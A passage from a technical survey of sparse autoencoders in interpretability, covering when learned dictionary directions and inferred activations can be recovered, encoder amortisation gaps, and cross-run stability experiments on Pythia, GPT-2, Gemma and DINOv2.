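where α depends on δ and is at most 1, and ζ measures how varied the activations are. If x has length at most one, ζ can't be much more than 1/√(1 − δ), so ε can't be much more than 1/(24√k) even for a perfect dictionary. For k = 40 this is about 0.007. The standard SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M has a mean squared error of 0.166 on inputs of length one, so its typical error is about 0.4. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about that SAE. It shows which properties push towards agreement, and the required error is far below what current SAEs reach.

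The approximate RIP is also harder to measure than it appears. Nelson and colleagues take the columns in a combined support, compute the eigenvalues of the matrix of their inner products, and average the squared distance of those eigenvalues from 1. A low average is some evidence that the activations are recoverable, but it doesn't guarantee it, because the theorem depends on the smallest eigenvalue. For example, if 80 columns are all perpendicular except for two that are identical, the average is only 0.025, compared with about 0.10 for 80 random columns, but the smallest eigenvalue is 0 and nobody can tell from x which of the two identical features is on.

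Finally, the theorem is about agreement between two SAEs. An analyst could treat the network's true features as the second SAE, and the theorem would then imply that the trained SAE is close to them. But the true features would have to satisfy all the same conditions, including the limit of k, and nobody can check whether they do. Nelson and colleagues therefore don't claim that their SAEs recover the true features.

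### What breaks the guarantees

Near-parallel directions are the simplest problem. If two columns have a cosine of 0.98, moving an activation of 1 from one to the other changes x by only 0.2. Nelson and colleagues also cite a finding that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions. If activations can't be negative, raising both activations in such a pair by the same amount leaves x almost unchanged.

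Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond* that an SAE recovers the true features in the limit where they are so rare that practically no two are ever on together. They also claim that this extreme sparsity is necessary, and give a counterexample with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If all three features are on equally, the last two cancel and the encoder returns feature 1 alone. (The printed version has only features 1 and 2 on, but in that case their encoder returns the correct code.) The counterexample supports their claim only for a one-step encoder that reuses the decoder's weights, since a spark above 2k makes codes with several active features unique.

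Correlated features cause a different failure, because they can change the directions too. Suppose a feature for Paris is on only when a feature for France is also on. For any number c,

z_P d_P + z_F d_F = z_P (d_P + c d_F) + (z_F − c z_P) d_F.

So an SAE can tilt the Paris direction towards France, reduce the France activation to compensate, and reconstruct x exactly as before. If both activations are always 1 on these tokens, setting c = 1 reduces the France activation to zero. The incorrect dictionary then gives the sparser code, so a sparsity penalty favours it. Theorem 3.6 excludes this case because no two tokens share Paris and no other feature. For the same reason, a feature that is on for every token violates the theorem's condition for every other feature.

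Even when the dictionary is known, reconstruction error weakens the basic inequality. With an error of 0.4 and δ = 0, the best possible value, two codes for the same x can differ by up to 0.8, when the codes themselves have a length of about 1. These are worst-case bounds, and codes on most tokens may agree much better than that, but this has to be measured because the theory doesn't guarantee it.

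The factor that multiplies 2ε grows with the number of active features, k. For a typical set of 2k random columns in 768 dimensions, it is about 1.5 at k = 40, 2.0 at k = 100 and 3.6 at k = 200, and it grows without limit as k approaches 384. The worst sets have larger factors. Raising k usually reduces ε, but the larger factor can offset that reduction, so a better reconstruction may not make the code more reliable.

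### When the network has too few dimensions

All these results assume that x is a linear function of the true activations, apart from a small error. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study when training would produce such a representation. They consider a classifier whose label probabilities depend on n′ independent linear combinations of the true activations. If x has at least n′ entries, then in the best possible network the part of x that affects the output is linear in the true activations. If x has fewer, the best representation is generally nonlinear, so the assumption x ≈ Dz fails before any question about sparse codes arises.

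There may still be far more features than n′. Zhou and Klindt prove that the learned linear map has the same null space, and therefore the same spark, as the map from the true activations to the n′ combinations. If that spark exceeds 2k and at most k features are on at once, the output-relevant part of x determines every activation.

In their synthetic tests, sparse inference with supervision recovered the activations almost perfectly at every sparsity level they tried. Dictionary learning without supervision did less well. Its features correlated with the true ones at about 0.86 when one feature was on at a time, and noticeably less as more were on. The activations were recoverable in these tests, so the shortfall came from learning the dictionary without labels.

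Zhou and Klindt's results don't cover an important case, in which a network stores sparse features in fewer dimensions than its output depends on, as the small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* do. Their result about nonlinear representations assumes that the true activations can take any value in some open region, which strictly sparse activations can't. Their result about sparse recovery assumes at least n′ dimensions.

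## Does the encoder compute the activations that could be recovered?

Even when x and D together determine the code, a sparse autoencoder may return a different one. O'Neill and colleagues prove that its one-layer encoder can't reproduce every sparse code, even where inference run separately on each input could, so the amortisation gap can't be zero.

### Why one layer is too few

For a small example of the problem, keep d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), but change the third direction to d₃ = (−1, −1). Suppose activations are graded and non-negative, and at most two features are on. Every x then has exactly one code, because the three directions divide the plane into three wedges, and the wedge containing x determines which features are on. For instance, (2, 1) lies between d₁ and d₂ and has the code (2, 1, 0), while (1, −1) lies between d₁ and d₃ and has the code (2, 0, 1).

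Now try to compute the first activation with z₁ = max(0, w·x + b). Turning on feature 2 while feature 1 is on must leave z₁ unchanged, so w·d₂ = 0. For the same reason, w·d₃ = 0. But d₁ = −d₂ − d₃, so w·d₁ = 0 as well, and the formula doesn't respond to feature 1 at all. One more layer solves the problem:

z₁ = max(0, x₁ + max(0, −x₂)),

where x₁ and x₂ are the entries of x. This formula gives 2 at both (2, 1) and (1, −1), and 0 whenever feature 1 is off.

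Theorem 3.1 of O'Neill and colleagues generalises this. Let x have N entries and D have K features, and suppose any code with up to k active features can occur, where k ≥ 2 and k·log(K/k) ≤ N < K. If D satisfies the restricted isometry property, then a sparse autoencoder with a one-layer encoder has a nonzero amortisation gap.

The proof compares the ranks of two matrices. For graded, non-negative activations it works like this:

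1. When feature i is on, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, so row i of W times x, plus the offset, must equal z_i.
2. Raising z_i by one must raise this number by one, so row i times d_i is 1.
3. Turning on another feature j must not change the number, so row i times d_j is 0.
4. This holds for every pair of features, so WD is the K × K identity matrix, which has rank K.
5. But W acts on vectors with only N entries, so WD has rank at most N, which is less than K.

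O'Neill and colleagues prove the theorem for ReLU. The same steps work for TopK, which also leaves the entries it keeps unchanged.

Under the theorem, an encoder succeeds only if it returns the exact activations for every permitted code. An encoder can fail this test and still identify which features are active. This happens, for example, when the decoder's columns are three unit-length directions 120 degrees apart and the encoder reuses them as its weights. If two features are both on at 1 and the third is off, the encoder returns ½ for each of the two and 0 for the third.

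This strictness also makes the theorem compatible with earlier, more favourable results. Rangamani and colleagues (2018) and Nguyen and colleagues (2019) showed that one-layer autoencoders can recover sparse codes. O'Neill and colleagues point out that such proofs typically assume that the weights start close to the true dictionary and that the codes are drawn at random from a well-behaved distribution, and establish only approximate recovery or success with high probability. An encoder could meet that standard and still be wrong on a few tokens. The result of Cui and colleagues for extremely rare features is also compatible, because the theorem requires k to be at least 2 and practically no two of their features are ever on together.

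### How many dimensions an approximate encoder needs

An analyst might accept small errors, so it matters how much a simple decoder loses when exactness isn't required. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, compare the number of entries that x needs under two kinds of decoder. With nonlinear recovery, classical compressed sensing needs a number proportional to k·log(K/k). With linear recovery, a weighted sum of the entries of x has to read each feature, and x needs at least on the order of

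(k² / log k) · log(K/k)

entries. The requirement therefore grows almost with the square of the number of active features, instead of in proportion to it. The total number of features matters much less, because it enters only through a logarithm in both cases.

Garg and colleagues also prove that adding an offset and a nonlinear activation function to a linear probe does not significantly increase the number of features it can read. Each output of a ReLU encoder is a probe of this kind, so the encoder has roughly the same limit as a purely linear decoder.

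Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that, with a million features and 100 active at once, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. They note that a typical transformer's 4,096 dimensions fall between the two. For the SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, the formula for linear recovery gives about 2,000 dimensions, well above the model's 768.

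These figures depend on setting the unknown constants in both formulas to one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues find that a constant of about 2 fits their nonlinear experiments, which would raise 920 to 1,840. A constant of 0.2 in the linear formula would lower 20,000 to 4,000, just low enough for the transformer to meet. The formulas show how quickly the two requirements diverge as more features are on, but they can't establish that a particular model is too small for a one-layer encoder.

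### How per-input inference finds a code

FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, is the main per-input method in these experiments. It looks for the code z that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …),

where a larger λ makes active features more costly. If activations can't be negative, each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the residual x − Dz, which is the part of x that the current code doesn't explain.
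2. For each feature, multiply the inner product of d_j and the residual by a small step size η, and add the result to z_j.
3. Subtract ηλ from every entry, and replace any negative result with zero.
4. Extrapolate a little further along the last change in the code, which speeds up convergence.

In the example with d₃ = (−1, −1), the vector x = (0, −1) has the code (1, 0, 1). With λ = 0.1, η = ⅓, no extrapolation, and a starting code of all zeros, the first iteration gives (0, 0, 0.3). It misses feature 1 because the contributions of features 1 and 3 cancel in the first entry of x. Subtracting 0.3 of d₃ leaves a residual of (0.3, −0.7), which has a positive inner product with d₁, so the second iteration turns feature 1 on and gives (0.07, 0, 0.4). The code converges to (0.7, 0, 0.8), which has the correct support, but the penalty has shrunk both activations. Fitting the two active features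 to x by least squares then gives exactly (1, 0, 1).

Starting from zero, the first iteration computes max(0, ηDᵀx − ηλ), which is a one-layer encoder with the decoder's own weights. Later iterations reduce its error. LISTA runs a fixed number of these iterations as network layers and learns each layer's weights. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite earlier work in which 10 to 20 such layers matched the quality of more than 100 FISTA iterations.

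Matching pursuit is a greedier alternative. It finds the column with the largest inner product with the residual, sets that feature's activation to the inner product, subtracts its contribution and repeats. It never revises an activation, which causes errors when columns overlap. Suppose x = d₁ + 0.5d₂, where the columns have length one and a cosine of 0.5. Matching pursuit sets the first activation to 1.25 instead of 1, because the inner product with d₁ includes part of feature 2's contribution. It then sets the second to 0.375 instead of 0.5. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this by refitting all the chosen activations after each choice.

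Running one of these algorithms on a trained SAE's frozen decoder is called inference-time optimisation. Some methods never train an encoder. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) builds a dictionary from a language model's own activation vectors, adding the ones that matching pursuit reconstructs worst from the existing dictionary.

Per-input inference finds a code that scores well on its objective, but the best-scoring code can still be wrong. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, explain that the usual sparse objective treats each image patch as independent of its neighbours, although objects usually span several patches. They trained an autoencoder that also uses neighbouring patches, and it recovered the true concepts better than standard autoencoders did in 288 of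 300 synthetic settings. Solving the usual objective perfectly for each patch would not supply this information about neighbours.

### How large the gap is in experiments

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data, where they knew the true codes. Most of their experiments used 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 features active at a time. To score each method, they paired every learned feature with a true one and averaged the absolute correlations between their activations. This score, the mean correlation coefficient, is 1 when recovery is perfect up to order and scale.

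They separated inference from dictionary learning by varying what each method was given:

- **True codes for training.** They trained encoders to predict the codes directly. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than a one-layer encoder.
- **True dictionary.** They trained encoders only to reconstruct x with the correct D. Encoders with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the one-layer encoder, and inference-time optimisation starting from the one-layer encoder's codes scored highest.
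- **Neither.** Each method had to learn its own dictionary. Sparse coding, which optimises the codes and the dictionary together without an encoder, scored over 10% higher than the rest. Encoders with a hidden layer had only a slight advantage over one-layer encoders, and inference-time optimisation scored about the same as both.

So better inference helped when the dictionary was correct, but optimising the codes for a dictionary learned by an SAE helped little. Sparse coding also learned a dictionary about 10% closer to the true one than the SAE did, so its advantage in the last case may come partly from better directions.

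A hidden layer helped slightly more in a larger test with known codes (1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features). Across different sizes, sparse coding led most clearly where compressed sensing theory predicts that the codes can be recovered. In most of these tests, every feature was equally common and independent of the others, which makes the task easier than it is with text. When O'Neill and colleagues made some features much more common than others and the methods had to learn the dictionary, scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6.

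They also compared three methods on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, using activation vectors with 768 entries and dictionaries with 16,896 features. The methods were an ordinary SAE, a method whose encoder had a hidden layer, and an algorithm that ran 100 optimisation steps for each input. To test whether the features were interpretable, they had GPT-4o describe 500 features per method, each from the examples that activated it most strongly. A second copy of GPT-4o used each description to predict which new examples would activate the feature. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and around 0.6 for the other two methods.

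This result answers a common worry that a more powerful encoder would find less interpretable features, but it provides little evidence about the amortisation gap. Each method had its own dictionary, so the comparison can't separate the effects of different directions from those of different inference. If closing the gap improved the score, the per-input method should also have scored highest, but it didn't. O'Neill and colleagues think that poor training held it back, and they don't explain why the hidden layer helped so much. A high F1 score shows that a description predicts when the feature fires, but not that the feature fires when the network uses the concept.

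*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the gap with a trained dictionary in which each column has only seven nonzero entries. A one-shot form of orthogonal matching pursuit chose about 82% of the same features as the encoder. Refitting the activations by least squares lowered the relative reconstruction error by 0.024 but took 2.6 times as much computation. For an ordinary dense dictionary, orthogonal matching pursuit was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder, so nobody is likely to run it over billions of tokens. The small improvement in reconstruction doesn't show which method chose the right features where their choices differed.

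### Wrong activations or wrong directions?

Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that the encoder isn't the main problem. They used artificial data with 50 to 10,000 features, random dictionaries, and activations spread evenly between 0 and 1. Most tests had 10 features on at a time and 5,000 training examples. They gave FISTA the true dictionary as an "oracle" to check that the activations were recoverable. They then compared ordinary SAEs with FISTA run on the SAEs' learned dictionaries, where FISTA started from either zero or the SAE's own code.

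| Dictionary | Inference | Typical mean correlation with true activations |
|---|---|---|
| True dictionary | FISTA | at least 0.95 |
| Learned with FISTA in alternating steps | FISTA | 0.75–0.95 |
| Learned by an SAE | SAE encoder | 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | FISTA from zero | 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | FISTA from the SAE's code | 0.15–0.4 |

Replacing the encoder made little difference. The learned columns had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions, so even a perfect inference method would have had the wrong features to choose from. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that dictionary learning is the bottleneck. (The paper gives two lower bounds for the oracle, 0.95 where it reports the experiment and 0.83 in its conclusion. It also carries a corrigendum, which concerns only the presentation of one table. Even 0.83 is far above the SAE results.)

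If this finding also holds for language models, the directions would seldom be right in practice while only the activations were uncertain. An analyst would have to question a feature's direction before asking whether the feature was active. The finding is the strongest experimental evidence against treating directions as the reliable part of a dictionary, and three details affect how far it extends.

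Some of the failure at large sizes may come from a lack of data. With 10,000 features, 10 of them on at a time, and 5,000 examples, each feature is on in only about five examples. Dictionary learning with FISTA also failed at this size, with a correlation of about 0.3. SAEs for language models, such as the one Nelson and colleagues trained, are trained on far more data relative to their size. But a lack of data can't explain all of the failure. With only 100 features, dictionary learning with FISTA reached about 0.98 once it had 1,000 examples, while ReLU and TopK autoencoders stayed at 0.35–0.45 even with 100,000. JumpReLU autoencoders, which set activations below a learned threshold to zero, fell below 0.1.

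Swapping the encoder also helps more in some cases than the table shows. Most of the comparisons used λ = 0.1, but at 5,000 features, raising λ to about 0.5 brought FISTA to 0.4 on some SAE dictionaries whose own encoders scored 0.25. That score is still far below the oracle's.

The clearest exception is the TopK autoencoder at 100 features, where training found nearly the right directions but the encoder still returned poor activations. Its decoder columns had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true directions, and FISTA on the frozen decoder scored about 0.87 on new combinations of features. Only about half of the features the encoder turned on were actually on, and its codes scored 0.35–0.45 in the experiment that varied the amount of data. That score and FISTA's come from different tests, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The exception does not hold at 5,000 features, where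 the directions were wrong too and only 3% of the features that TopK turned on were correct.

These results fit those of O'Neill and colleagues, who found that better inference helped with the true dictionary but not with one learned by an SAE. A bad dictionary hides the encoder's errors, because no choice among the wrong directions gives the right code. A better dictionary would reveal those errors but not remove them, because Theorem 3.1 applies even to the true dictionary.

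Refitting the activations, a standard repair, can also make them less accurate when the support is bad. At 5,000 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues refitted the SAEs' activations by least squares without changing which features were on, and the correlation with the true activations fell. Refitting on a fixed support can't worsen the reconstruction of x, so the lower error in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* needn't mean that its activations moved closer to the true ones.

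### New combinations of features

An encoder learns from the combinations of features in its training data, so it may do worse on combinations it hasn't seen. To test this, Barin-Pacela and colleagues paired feature 1 only with features from one half of the dictionary during training, and only with features from the other half at test time. FISTA with the true dictionary still worked, because it solves for the activations of each x separately and doesn't learn from training data. The SAEs generally did worse on the new combinations than on the familiar ones.

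A more powerful encoder doesn't necessarily prevent this. In a version with three features in two dimensions, an encoder with an added hidden layer of 256 units recovered the activations almost perfectly for the pairs in its training data. But it assigned every point from the unseen pair to one of the training pairs, even though the true code was recoverable. An SAE could therefore score well on ordinary text and still misidentify which features are active in an unusual passage.

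The true codes are unknown for language models, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues used a probing test, in which a simple classifier predicts a text's label from its code. They followed SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. For Pythia-70M, they trained dictionaries of 2,048 features on 50,000 tokens and used eight text-classification datasets. For Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, they used dictionaries of 16,384 features.

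Probing can show whether a code is useful for predicting a label, but it can't show whether the activations are correct or whether an error comes from the encoder or the dictionary. In their artificial data, the mean correlation between a linear probe's estimates and the true activations fell to 0.07 as the number of features grew. The same probe could still separate examples by the label, with an AUC of about 0.93 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A classifier needs only some information that correlates with the label, and an activation vector can contain plenty of it even when the decoder gets most individual features wrong.

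## Do dictionaries trained on real models have stable directions and unstable activations?

Researchers can't check a trained dictionary against a language model's true features, because nobody knows them. They can instead train the same sparse autoencoder several times from different random starting weights and compare the runs. If the data determine the directions but not the activations, the runs should learn nearly the same directions but produce different activations for the same inputs. Most such comparisons cover only the directions. Nelson and colleagues compared both, and they describe their measurements of activation stability as the first direct ones.

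### Measuring agreement between two runs

An analyst first has to pair the columns of the two dictionaries. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose column a₁ from one run has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with columns b₁ and b₂ from the other, and a₂ has cosines of 0.85 and 0.1 with them. Pairing the closest columns first joins a₁ to b₁ and leaves a₂ with b₂, for an average of 0.5. The Hungarian algorithm joins a₁ to b₂ and a₂ to b₁, for an average of 0.825. Matching each column to its nearest neighbour is faster, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that it matched almost the same features in its tests.

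Direction similarity is the average absolute cosine of the pairs. For two random dictionaries with 4,096 columns in 768 dimensions, the average would be about 0.14. A cosine of 0.8 is far above that, but it still means an angle of 37 degrees. One column then equals 0.8 times the other plus a perpendicular part of length 0.6. If both columns are estimates of the same true direction, at least one of them is off by at least 18 degrees.

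The average also doesn't show how the cosines are spread. An average of 0.81 could mean that every pair is 36 degrees apart, or that 78% of the columns match perfectly and the rest match only by chance.

The same pairing aligns the codes. Support overlap, or intersection over union, is the number of features active in both codes divided by the number active in either. If two supports of 40 features share half their features, their overlap is 20/60, or 0.33. Two random supports of 40 out of 4,096 would score about 0.005. Code error is the length of the difference between the two codes, divided by the average length of a code. It depends mostly on the large activations, whereas support overlap counts every active feature equally.

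### Four variants on artificial and real data

Nelson and colleagues trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 4,096 features and 40 active at a time:

- **TopK** is the standard version.
- **AbsTopK** keeps the 40 entries that are largest in absolute value, so activations can be negative and one column can represent both a direction and its opposite.
- **iSAE** adds a penalty to AbsTopK that pushes the 80 columns with the largest encoder outputs on a token towards right angles.
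- **iSAE-ME** also replaces the one-step encoder with five steps similar to LISTA's.

The artificial data consisted of noiseless vectors with 768 entries, built from 4,096 known directions that were either independent or clustered. The real data came from layer 12 of Pythia-160M and from DINOv2, an image model that computes an activation vector for each patch of a picture. Nelson and colleagues also discarded the encoders and ran orthogonal matching pursuit with the learned dictionaries.

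| Data | Variant | Reconstruction error | Direction similarity | Support overlap, encoder | Support overlap, matching pursuit | Code error, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, independent | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 | 0.882 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 | 0.557 |
| | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 | 0.558 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.020 |
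| Artificial, clustered | TopK | 0.357 | 0.633 | 0.149 | 0.250 | 0.840 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.303 | 0.804 | 0.393 | 0.675 | 0.637 |
| | iSAE | 0.319 | 0.843 | 0.497 | 0.706 | 0.526 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.040 | 0.932 | 0.873 | 0.877 | 0.219 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.492 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.212 |
| | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.256 |
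| | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.297 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 | 0.442 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 | 0.424 |
| | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 | 0.372 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 | 0.451 |

AbsTopK on independent artificial directions comes close to having stable directions and unstable activations. Its dictionary columns differed by only about 21 degrees between runs, but its encoders agreed on about 26 of 40 active features. Matching pursuit on the same dictionaries agreed on about 38, so the dictionaries were good enough for consistent codes and the encoder caused the disagreement. With the five-step encoder, both the directions and the sets of active features agreed almost perfectly between runs.

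TopK did badly on the artificial data, but that is weak evidence about how it behaves on language models, because about half of the true activations in this test were negative and TopK can't return negative ones.

On Pythia-160M, two TopK runs shared about 23 of 40 active features, and their dictionary columns differed by about 36 degrees. AbsTopK runs shared about 31 features, and their columns differed by less. The AbsTopK code error of 0.212 means that features active in only one run made up at most about 5% of the code's squared length on a typical token, so most of these features were weakly active. The corresponding limit for TopK is about 24%, so some of the features active in only one run could have been strongly active.

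The variant with the lowest reconstruction error, iSAE-ME, had the least stable directions and supports on both real models, so an analyst who chose a dictionary by reconstruction error would have picked the least stable one. A standard probing test wouldn't have revealed this instability either. On Pythia-160M, all four variants scored between 0.906 and 0.909 at predicting labels from a few features, although their support overlaps ranged from 0.375 to 0.631.

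### Why the codes disagree on real data

Matching pursuit involves no training, so it always returns the same code for the same x and dictionary (apart from ties), even where x doesn't determine the true code. In the three-feature example, it would select feature 3 at x = (1, 1) every time. If it gives different codes for the same x in two runs, the difference must come from their dictionaries.

For TopK on Pythia-160M, the overlap was only 0.350, so the dictionaries differed enough to change almost half of the active features. The directions themselves differ too much for this to be a case of fixed directions with undetermined activations.

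If 78% of the columns matched perfectly and the rest only by chance, the encoders could agree on about 31 of 40 active features. They agreed on 23, so differences in the directions would explain about nine of the 17 disagreements, and differences in the activations about eight. The real cosines are probably more spread out, so this split is only a rough estimate. Training two encoders on one frozen dictionary would be a cleaner test.

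Direction stability can also fall while code stability rises. On Pythia-160M, the iSAE penalty slightly lowered direction similarity compared with AbsTopK, from 0.873 to 0.858, but raised matching-pursuit overlap from 0.398 to 0.472. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to better conditioning, because a small change in columns that are active together has less effect on the code when those columns are closer to perpendicular. This result from a real model, rather than a constructed example, supports the point of their Theorem 3.2 that a stable dictionary isn't enough for stable codes.

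With the penalty, however, the trained encoders agreed less, and their overlap fell from 0.631 to 0.526. On both real models, the encoders agreed more than matching pursuit did, which is the reverse of the artificial results. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training difficulties cause most of the remaining instability. The encoders may share the same mistakes, so their higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that they are more accurate.

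### How many directions recur

Studies that compare only the decoder columns cover more models and more runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M (an MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately). They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both. They counted a feature as shared if the Hungarian algorithm matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder using either encoder weights or decoder columns, and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

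Only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. When Paulo and Belrose increased the number of Pythia runs to nine, about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no partner in any other run. Some of these unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to definite articles and other common words in legal language, while its nearest partner in another run responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

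In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that better architectures can make dictionaries much more consistent. They trained seven kinds of autoencoder on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features and three runs each. TopK had the highest direction similarity, 0.82, and the standard ReLU version had the lowest, 0.47. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 features and two runs each, the figures were 0.79 and 0.57. These are best cases, because Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest similarity for each architecture.

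A similarity of 0.82 and a shared fraction of 42% are compatible because partial matches raise an average cosine, but Paulo and Belrose count a pair with a cosine of 0.69 as not shared. They also require the encoder weights to match, and they used a dictionary twice as large on a different part of the model. In their tests, adding features or allowing more active features reduced the shared fraction, while longer training increased it.

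The papers conflict about which architecture is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU dictionaries more stable than TopK ones, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* supports their finding. Its main experiment compares 96 TopK runs on GPT-2. A feature counts as stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. By this standard, 52% of TopK features were stable, compared with 81% for a ReLU autoencoder with about the same number of active features.

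Rarely active features may explain part of the conflict. Song and colleagues note that their ReLU dictionaries contained many features that almost never fired, which lowered the average. ReLU was stable on GPT-2, but its reconstruction explained less of the variance than TopK's (83% compared with 89%).

Frequent features are much more stable between runs than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M, the most frequent features had an average cosine of 0.96 between runs, and the rarest had 0.51. The average for a whole dictionary is therefore a poor guide to the stability of a rare feature.

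In the GPT-2 experiment, about 10% of TopK features were unstable, meaning that at most 5% of the other runs contained a match. With 10 billion training tokens instead of the usual 1 billion, about 8% were still unstable. The unstable features weren't random, because those from different runs occupied much the same subspace even though the individual columns differed.

An artificial test with 100 true directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a plane, suggests how this can happen. The other 80 recurred in almost every run, but those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of columns span the same plane, so training can find the plane without finding the same directions each time. For features like these, an analyst could reasonably make claims about the subspace but not about a single column.

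### Dictionaries of different sizes

Repeating a run at the same dictionary size can't show whether the directions depend on that size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, from 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma-2-2B. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made up of atomic features, which don't break down into simpler ones.

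One way to test whether a dictionary is complete is to add features from a larger dictionary and see whether its reconstruction improves. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every column of the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstruction, so they contained information it lacked. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

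Leask and colleagues tested whether features were atomic by training a second autoencoder on the columns of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It approximated each column as a sum of about four simpler directions. The column for Albert Einstein, for example, included directions for scientists, famous people and German. These sums explained 55% of the variance in the columns. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, versus 20% by chance.

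Leask and colleagues attribute this to the pressure for sparsity. A small dictionary might represent a blue square with one feature for "blue" and one for "square". A larger dictionary has room for a separate "blue square" feature, which reduces the number of active features from two to one.

A dictionary that contains both a composite column and its parts has the same ambiguity as the three-feature example, where d₃ = d₁ + d₂. Enlarging a dictionary can therefore change its directions and make its activations harder to recover. But the evidence that large dictionaries consist of composites is partial, because the simpler directions left almost half of the variance unexplained.

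### When runs agree for the wrong reasons

A canonical dictionary would have to recur in every successful run, so unstable directions count against any claim to have found one, but they don't prove that the true directions are missing. Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with 160 features on artificial data that had only 80. The best-matching columns had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true directions, but the similarity between runs was 0.77. The first figure covers only the best 80 columns, while the second also includes the 80 surplus ones.

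Stable directions can also be wrong, because two runs with the same objective share its biases. A sparsity penalty can tilt the Paris direction towards France in every run. Mencattini and colleagues criticise another objective, which scores a picture patch by patch. Shuffling the patches together with their codes doesn't change the score, so the objective can't favour features that cover a whole object over features that cover scattered pieces of it. Training more dictionaries with this objective wouldn't expose the problem.

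Runs may also be less independent than they appear. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind used the same random seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models. They think this probably explains why another team found good matches between features in neighbouring layers. Paulo and Belrose's own runs and those in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* started from different weights but used the same data in the same order, so comparing them shows only the effect of the starting weights.

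Even so, comparing runs reveals a failure that plausible feature descriptions miss. When *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* repeats the GPT-2 experiment on a network with random weights, the fraction of stable features falls sharply, but automatically written descriptions of the features can still score well.

### Which dictionaries fit the description

AbsTopK on independent artificial directions is the best example of fixed directions with undetermined activations, although the activations were undetermined only because the encoder was too simple. Among the dictionaries trained on real models, AbsTopK on Pythia-160M comes closest. Its directions are only approximately fixed, with columns about 29 degrees apart. About three-quarters of its active features agree, and its strongest activations are fairly stable.

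In the standard TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M, both directions and activations are considerably unstable, and slightly more so in iSAE-ME. For very large dictionaries, such as the one for Llama 3 8B, and for rare features in general, the directions are too unstable for the description "stable directions and unstable activations" to apply.

Frequent features in TopK dictionaries, and most features in the ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2, have directions that recur. These features are good candidates for having stable directions and unstable activations, but the studies that found the recurring directions compared only weights, so it isn't known whether the activations recur too. The direct evidence about activations comes from one small language model and one image model.

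## Is the direction or the inferred activation the object of study?

Researchers mean different things by "feature" when they write that "a feature fired" or that "a feature caused this answer". Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, call the nature of features "a hotly debated topic". The word can mean at least four things: a direction, a detector, a property of the input, or a causal role. Whether there is anything left to find out once we know that a token has x = (1, 1) depends on which meaning we use, since the token could come from a recipe or a French legal text.

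### Four meanings of "feature"

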